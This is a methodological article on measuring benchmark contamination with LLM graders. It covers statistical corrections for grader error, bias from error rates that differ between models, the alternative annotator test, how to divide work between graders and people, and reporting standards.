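| Method | Contamination score | 95% margin |
|---|---:|---:|
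| Grader alone, 900 answers | 0.30 | ±3.0 points |
| Human labels alone, 200 answers | 0.20 | ±5.5 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 0.19 | ±6.9 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.19 | ±5.6 |
| PPI++ | 0.20 | ±4.3 |

The grader alone gives the worst estimate. Its margin of error is the smallest because it doesn't account for the grader's bias. Neither basic correction is more precise than using the 200 human labels alone. Only PPI++ gains precision from the 900 extra verdicts. Lee, Zeng and colleagues found something similar on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models answered better. None of the seven graders they tried was accurate enough for Rogan-Gladen to beat human labels alone, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

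Rogan-Gladen has an advantage when the base rate changes. Suppose the examiner reuses the 200 labels for a more contaminated set, in which the grader flags 60% of the answers. Prediction-powered inference again subtracts 11 points and gives 49%. Rogan-Gladen gives 56%, which is right if sensitivity and specificity have stayed the same. The 11-point excess came mostly from false alarms on clean answers, and the new set has fewer clean answers. An examiner who can label a random sample of the new set should use PPI++. Otherwise Rogan-Gladen is the safer choice, if there is good reason to think sensitivity and specificity carry over.

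### Error rates that differ between models

If a grader has the same sensitivity and specificity for every inspected model, and the two sum to more than 1, a model with a higher true score also has a higher expected observed score. Thakur and colleagues found that even a mediocre grader can rank models well. Mistral 7B often disagreed with people about individual trivia answers, but its ranking of nine models had a correlation of 0.98 with the human ranking.

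Rankings can be wrong when the grader's error rates differ between models. For example, model A may write confident, detailed answers that cause many false alarms, while model B writes short answers in which the grader misses some real exposure.

| | Model A | Model B | B minus A |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| True contamination score | 0.20 | 0.25 | +0.05 |
| Grader's sensitivity | 0.95 | 0.85 | |
| Grader's specificity | 0.85 | 0.95 | |
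| Observed score | 0.31 | 0.25 | −0.06 |
| Corrected with A's rates for both | 0.20 | 0.125 | −0.075 |

Model B is more contaminated but looks cleaner. Correcting both scores with the rates measured on model A makes the comparison worse.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case of this in a test of biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen2.5-7B, but appeared 12.7 points less accurate when Mistral Large graded the answers. A Rogan-Gladen correction that used the same error rates for both models increased the false gap to 33.0 points. The grader's J was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 14 or 15 points. A second grader, Gemma 4 31B, also underrated Gemma 3, so a grader's bias towards its own model family can't explain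 the error.

Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each inspected model and reporting the difference with its margin of error. If the difference is clear, the models can't share a correction. Sharing one can be unsafe even without a clear difference. On math questions, the two models were only 0.3 points apart and the difference in J was within the margin of error, yet the shared correction gave Qwen a lead of 8.9 points.

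For contamination scores, the examiner should therefore label a random sample of answers from each model. The examiner should also sample from each contamination level, because a grader may judge recitations more accurately than general knowledge. It is best to report models with close scores as tied. A simple check is to count how many verdicts would have to change to remove the difference between two models. In *Validating the Comparison*, changing seven of 600 labels removed one difference, while removing another would have required changing 50.

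### From wrong verdicts to DCR's adjusted accuracy

In the DCR procedure, a grader's errors also affect the inspected model's adjusted accuracy, which is its accuracy multiplied by one minus the DCR factor. Xu and colleagues calculate the factor by treating each contamination score as partly low, medium or high. A score of 0.50, for example, is entirely medium, and a score of 0.70 is two-thirds high. Five rules then translate these into degrees of risk:

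| Contamination scores | Risk |
|---|---|
| All four low | Negligible |
| L1 medium, or L2 low | Minor |
| Medium on average across the levels | Moderate |
| L1 or L2 high | Significant |
| L3 or L4 high | Severe |

Each degree of risk covers a range of factor values, centered on 0.3 for minor risk, 0.5 for moderate and 0.7 for significant. The final factor is a weighted average of the ranges that the scores trigger.

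These rules explain why the factor barely moved when Xu and colleagues changed one model's L3 score on GSM8K from 0.50 to zero. The L1 score of 0.70 triggered "significant" and the L2 score of 0.13 triggered "minor", and those two labels alone average about 0.49. The L3 score only strengthened "moderate", whose center is also close to 0.49.

Ten correct detections at L3 can therefore have almost no effect on the factor, which is much more sensitive to an increase in the L3 score. By our calculation from the published rules, four more "yes" verdicts would raise the same score from 0.50 to 0.70, trigger "severe" and increase the factor to about 0.58. The model's adjusted accuracy would fall from 37.8% to about 31%.

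False alarms can also penalize a clean model. A low L2 score always triggers "minor" risk, so the published rules give a factor of about 0.20 even when all four scores are zero. But Xu and colleagues report a factor of 0 for several models, and their lowest nonzero factor is 20.67%. They probably treated models with no "yes" verdicts as a special case, although the paper describes only a rule that sets factors below 0.02 to zero.

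If so, a few false alarms could raise a clean model's factor from 0 to about 0.2. With the 17% false-alarm rate at every level, the factor would be about 0.22, which would lower an accuracy of 60% to 47%. Using the better grader, with a rate of 8%, would raise that result only to 48%. The examiner should therefore correct the four scores before applying the rules. To see how much the remaining uncertainty matters, the examiner can recalculate the factor for many plausible sets of corrected scores and report the range.

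The adjusted figure wouldn't estimate what the model can do even if every verdict were correct. The adjustment pulls accuracy towards zero, but a model with no benefit from contamination should still do as well as guessing. Qwen2.5-7B's adjusted accuracy on SST-2 is 30.65%, which is worse than guessing, and a model with that true accuracy could reach 69% by reversing every answer.

Xu and colleagues interpret this result as very low performance on "truly novel examples", although they warn against reading the figure as true performance. An examiner can avoid this confusion by reporting the original accuracy next to the four corrected contamination scores and their margins of error.

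## Deciding when a grader can replace human annotators

A natural way to decide whether a grader can replace a human annotator is to compare its error rates with those of another annotator. In the DCR comparison, o3-mini at high effort matched 92.25% of the human labels, but this figure doesn't show whether a second annotator would have matched more or fewer.

If each annotator independently misjudges 5% of the answers, two annotators agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of them. A grader that agrees with one annotator on 92.25% of the answers then does at least as well as a second annotator would. But if each annotator misjudges only 2%, two annotators agree on 96.1%, and the same grader does worse than a second annotator.

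In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) test whether GPT-4o can replace human annotators. In one dataset, crowdworkers chose among 16 types of relation between two words. GPT-4o matched the majority label on only 38% of the items but passed the test, because any two crowdworkers agreed only 33% of the time. In another, experts picked the better of two chatbot conversations, and GPT-4o failed despite matching the majority on 68% of the items. The second dataset had just 120 items, which made it harder to pass, but judging by accuracy alone would still have put the two cases in the wrong order.

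### The alternative annotator test

The test needs at least three people who have independently labeled the same items. With annotators A, B and C, it works as follows:

1. Leave out A, and use B and C as the standard.
2. For each answer, compare how many of B and C agree with the grader and how many agree with A. Whichever matches more of them wins that answer, and a tie counts for both.
3. Calculate the share of answers on which the grader does at least as well as A, and the share on which A does at least as well as the grader.
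4. Subtract an allowance, ε, from A's share, because the grader is cheaper. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowdworkers.
5. Use a paired t-test to check whether the grader's share is significantly higher than A's reduced share. If so, the grader wins against A.
6. Repeat the comparison for B and C, with a stricter significance threshold to account for the three tests. The grader passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators, which here means two.

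As an invented example, suppose the grader and A give the same verdict on 88 of 100 answers, which all count as ties. On the other 12, B and C both agree with A seven times, both agree with the grader three times, and disagree with each other twice. Those last two also count as ties, making 90 in total. The grader therefore does at least as well as A on 93 answers, and A does at least as well as the grader on 97.

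The grader is therefore 4 points behind. It wins easily with the expert allowance of 20 points. With an allowance of 10 points, it loses because the p-value is about 0.03, just above the most lenient cutoff for three tests (0.027).

The result often depends on the allowance. When Calderon and colleagues varied it for four models, nearly all of them failed on every dataset at allowances below 0.05 and passed on almost every dataset at allowances above 0.3.

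An allowance of 0.2 is also too large when few answers are contaminated. A grader that always answers "clean" loses to an annotator only on answers that all three annotators call contaminated. If those make up 10% of the set and the annotators agree on every answer, the grader is 0.1 behind each of them. With 100 answers, it would still count as beating all three without detecting any contamination.

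Calderon and colleagues noticed the same problem in ratings of whether summaries were consistent with their source, where 89% of the items had the top score. They weight the items so that each label counts equally. The grader that always answers "clean" would then be 50 points behind and fail. Tests of contamination graders should use these weights.

### How often models pass

Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024 and earlier on ten datasets. At least one model passed on eight of the datasets with a plain prompt, and on a ninth when four labeled examples were added to the prompt.

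Results also varied within a dataset. On images of skin lesions, every model passed when judging color but did poorly on shape. The examiner should therefore test a contamination grader separately on each level.

The test usually needs 50 to 100 items, or up to about 150 with an allowance of 0.1. Two recent studies used it at this scale, each with three graduate students as annotators, and the graders passed every time. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026), a study of the inner workings of language models, used 50 items for each of two tasks. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026), which examines questions with false assumptions, used sets of 74 and 72 items.

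A newer test allows different people to label different items. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label and measures how much disagreement rises. By default, the model passes if disagreement rises by at most 10%. Across 20 datasets and 18 models, 35.3% of the 201 combinations passed, or 47.3% when each model used its best prompt.

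Whether a model passed the test depended more on the task than on the model. Every model passed on a set of restaurant reviews, but none passed on a dataset about loneliness, even though the human annotators agreed almost perfectly on that dataset. A grader may therefore do poorly on a task that people judge consistently.

One dataset of images had known correct labels, so Omar and colleagues could check whether the test picked the right graders. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as a typical annotator, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. Such labels are seldom available for contamination grading, and neither test can detect mistakes that the grader shares with the annotators.

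### Why the DCR labels are not enough

Nobody can run either test on the published DCR results. Both require at least three human labels and the grader's verdict for each answer, and Xu and colleagues published neither.

Collecting the missing labels would be fairly quick. If three people each judged 100 answers per level at 10 seconds an answer, the work would take about 3 hours and 20 minutes in total.

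Calderon and colleagues also describe a version for researchers who trust one expert's labels. It compares how often the grader and several less expert annotators match the expert. This might suit LIAR2, since two members of the DCR team created the dataset.

### Four ways to divide the work

A grader that passes can replace an additional annotator, but its contamination scores may still be biased. The test doesn't measure sensitivity or specificity, which the examiner needs in order to correct the scores. How much human work remains depends on the arrangement.

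| Arrangement | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Humans only | Two or three annotators for every answer | The work grows with every answer |
| Grader first, humans review positives | Annotators for the flagged answers | Missed cases stay hidden |
| Grader with a human-labeled random sample | Independent labels on flagged and unflagged answers, often 200 or more | Individual verdicts outside the sample remain uncertain |
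| Grader only | An earlier test of the same grader and prompt on similar questions and models | Nobody notices if the error rates change |

Reviewing the positives removes false alarms, to the extent that the reviewers are right, but gives no information about missed cases. Suppose a grader judges two sets of 1,000 answers:

| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Contaminated answers | 126 | 200 |
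| Flags that reviewers confirm | 120 | 120 |
| Flags that reviewers reject | 120 | 120 |
| Contaminated answers the grader missed | 6 | 80 |

In both sets, the reviewers find that half of the grader's 240 flags are correct, but its sensitivity is 95% on set A and 60% on set B. To detect this difference, the reviewers would also have to check some of the 760 unflagged answers in each set. In a random sample of 100, they should find about one missed case in set A and ten or eleven in set B. Even if they found none, roughly 20 missed cases could remain among the 760.

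Balepur and colleagues learned how many online items their checker missed only because their human-labeled sample included unflagged ones.

Reviewers may be inclined to agree with the grader when they know it has flagged an answer. The examiner can reduce this bias by mixing flagged and unflagged answers and hiding the grader's verdicts. Including unflagged answers also lets the examiner estimate how many answers the grader should have flagged but didn't.

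"Fantastic Bugs," from Stanford AI Lab, uses a model to screen benchmark questions for faults, rather than contamination, before experts review them. The model receives a question, the official answer and several models' responses. It decides whether the question is valid and, if not, names the type of fault and gives a short reason for the experts to check.

The lab reports that OpenAI's o1 identified invalid questions among the first 100 in GSM8K with 98% precision. This is hard to reconcile with the lab's count of about 30 invalid questions, because wrongly flagging even one valid question would have lowered precision to about 97%. The 98% may be overall accuracy, which would mean two mistakes in 100 questions. The lab doesn't report how many invalid questions the model missed.

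The lab also used statistics to find suspicious questions, such as those that generally strong models tend to get wrong. Experts checked the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks and confirmed up to 84% of them as faulty. People had already identified 88 invalid questions in GSM8K, so the lab could measure how many of those the statistics missed. Each statistic found many faults early on and then leveled off, leaving others undetected.

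### One model and 80 questions

Suppose an examiner is deciding whether to trust a model's LIAR2 score before choosing the model for a project. A false alarm might lead the examiner to reject a good model, and a miss might lead to choosing one whose score is inflated. With 20 questions per level, one error of either kind changes a contamination score by 0.05. Neither error is disastrous, since the examiner can still try the model on new material.

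People should judge all 80 answers, because testing whether a grader could replace them would take about as many labels as the job itself. At 10 seconds an answer, three annotators would need about 40 minutes in total. They can still use the grader as an inexpensive check by looking again at any answer where its label differs from the majority label.

The choice changes if the examiner plans to repeat the check on every new version of the model. The examiner can use human labels from the first few rounds to test the grader, then use the grader for later rounds, with humans labeling a small sample each time.

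### Thousands of answers across many models

Suppose a leaderboard's operators want to compare 20 models, each of which answers 80 questions five times. That makes 8,000 answers, or 400 per model. A single false alarm or miss changes a model's share of contaminated answers by only 0.25 percentage points. Errors that are more common on some models than on others matter much more, because they can put the models in the wrong order.

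The operators should have a grader label all the answers and people label a random sample of each model's answers. With 50 labels per model, people judge 1,000 answers instead of 8,000, which takes about 3 hours instead of 22. Two more annotators can each label 100 of those answers for the replacement test.

This is enough to find large differences between models. If 20% of the answers are contaminated and the grader has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.85, PPI++ gives each model a margin of error of about 8.5 points, compared with 11 from the human labels alone. Two models would have to differ by about 12 points for the difference to be clear, and by somewhat more in practice, because a model's five answers to the same question tend to be similar.

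Separate scores for each contamination level would need far more labels. With 50 labels per level for each model, people would have to judge 4,000 answers, and the grader would save only half the work.

If the grader fails the replacement test, the operators should have people judge one attempt per question instead. That is 1,600 answers, about four and a half hours of work for one person. If the operators only want to pick a few models for closer study, they can use the grader alone and treat the ranking as provisional.

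### A public accusation

An examiner who publicly accuses a developer of training on a test set needs much stronger evidence. A false accusation can harm both their reputations, and a later correction may not undo the damage. If the examiner misses contamination, an inflated score stays in place, but the examiner can reopen the case when better evidence appears.

Even a very accurate grader raises too many false alarms for this purpose. If it wrongly flags 1% of clean answers, a clean model that gives 80 answers has a 55% chance of at least one flag. Checking more models increases the risk. A procedure that wrongly classifies one clean model in a thousand as contaminated has about a 5% chance of making that mistake at least once across 50 clean models.

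It is best to run the grader first and have people review every answer it flags. Three annotators should judge the flagged answers blind, mixed with answers from other models. If the grader misses signs of contamination, the case against a model is weaker but not false. However, the examiner can't conclude that the other models are clean, because the grader may have missed signs in their answers too.

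Human review can't rule out lucky guesses, so the examiner should also ask the same questions of models whose training ended before the benchmark was released. If those models give similar answers, the suspected model's answers are not evidence of contamination.

Evidence from outside the model's answers can also help. Infini-gram mini's *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System* lists the percentage of each benchmark's entries that appear in several public collections of web text. A high percentage shows that a developer could easily have collected the test items by accident, but it doesn't prove that the developer of the model being tested did so.

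Statistical guarantees need careful reading because some concern the wrong kind of error. *Controllable Contamination Detection for Reliable LLM Evaluation with Statistical Guarantees* describes a method that limits the share of contaminated items among those it keeps as clean. This is useful for cleaning up a benchmark, but it doesn't limit how often the method calls a clean item contaminated.

An accusation worded as "the model completed 12 test items word for word" is easier to defend than one worded as "the developer trained on the test set", which many readers would take to mean that the developer did so on purpose. The examiner should also let the developer respond before publication.

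If the developer releases the training data, the examiner can search it for the test items and may not need a grader. A lower standard of proof is reasonable if the examiner only wants to leave a doubtful score out of an internal report.

### What to report

Readers can judge a grader only if the examiner reports how it worked and how it compared with people. The DCR paper includes some of this information:

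| Item | What to report | In the DCR paper |
|---|---|---|
| Grader version | The exact model name, with its date | Yes |
| Effort setting | The setting for every run | For two of the three o3-mini runs |
| Prompt | The full text, including any examples and reference entries | Yes |
| Labeled sample | How the examiner chose the answers, how many people judged each one, and how many they called contaminated | Size, source and a vague selection rule |
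| Human agreement | Kappa between annotators, before any discussion | No |
| Sensitivity and specificity | Both rates with margins of error, for each level and inspected model | No |
| Grader's kappa | Agreement with the human labels beyond chance | No |
| Replacement test | The allowance, the reason for it, and how many annotators the grader beat | No |
| Cost | The grader's bill and the hours of human work | The bill, and a rough estimate of the time for the manual procedure |

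The examiner should also publish the individual verdicts next to each annotator's labels. Readers could then calculate the agreement figures themselves and run the replacement test with a different allowance.
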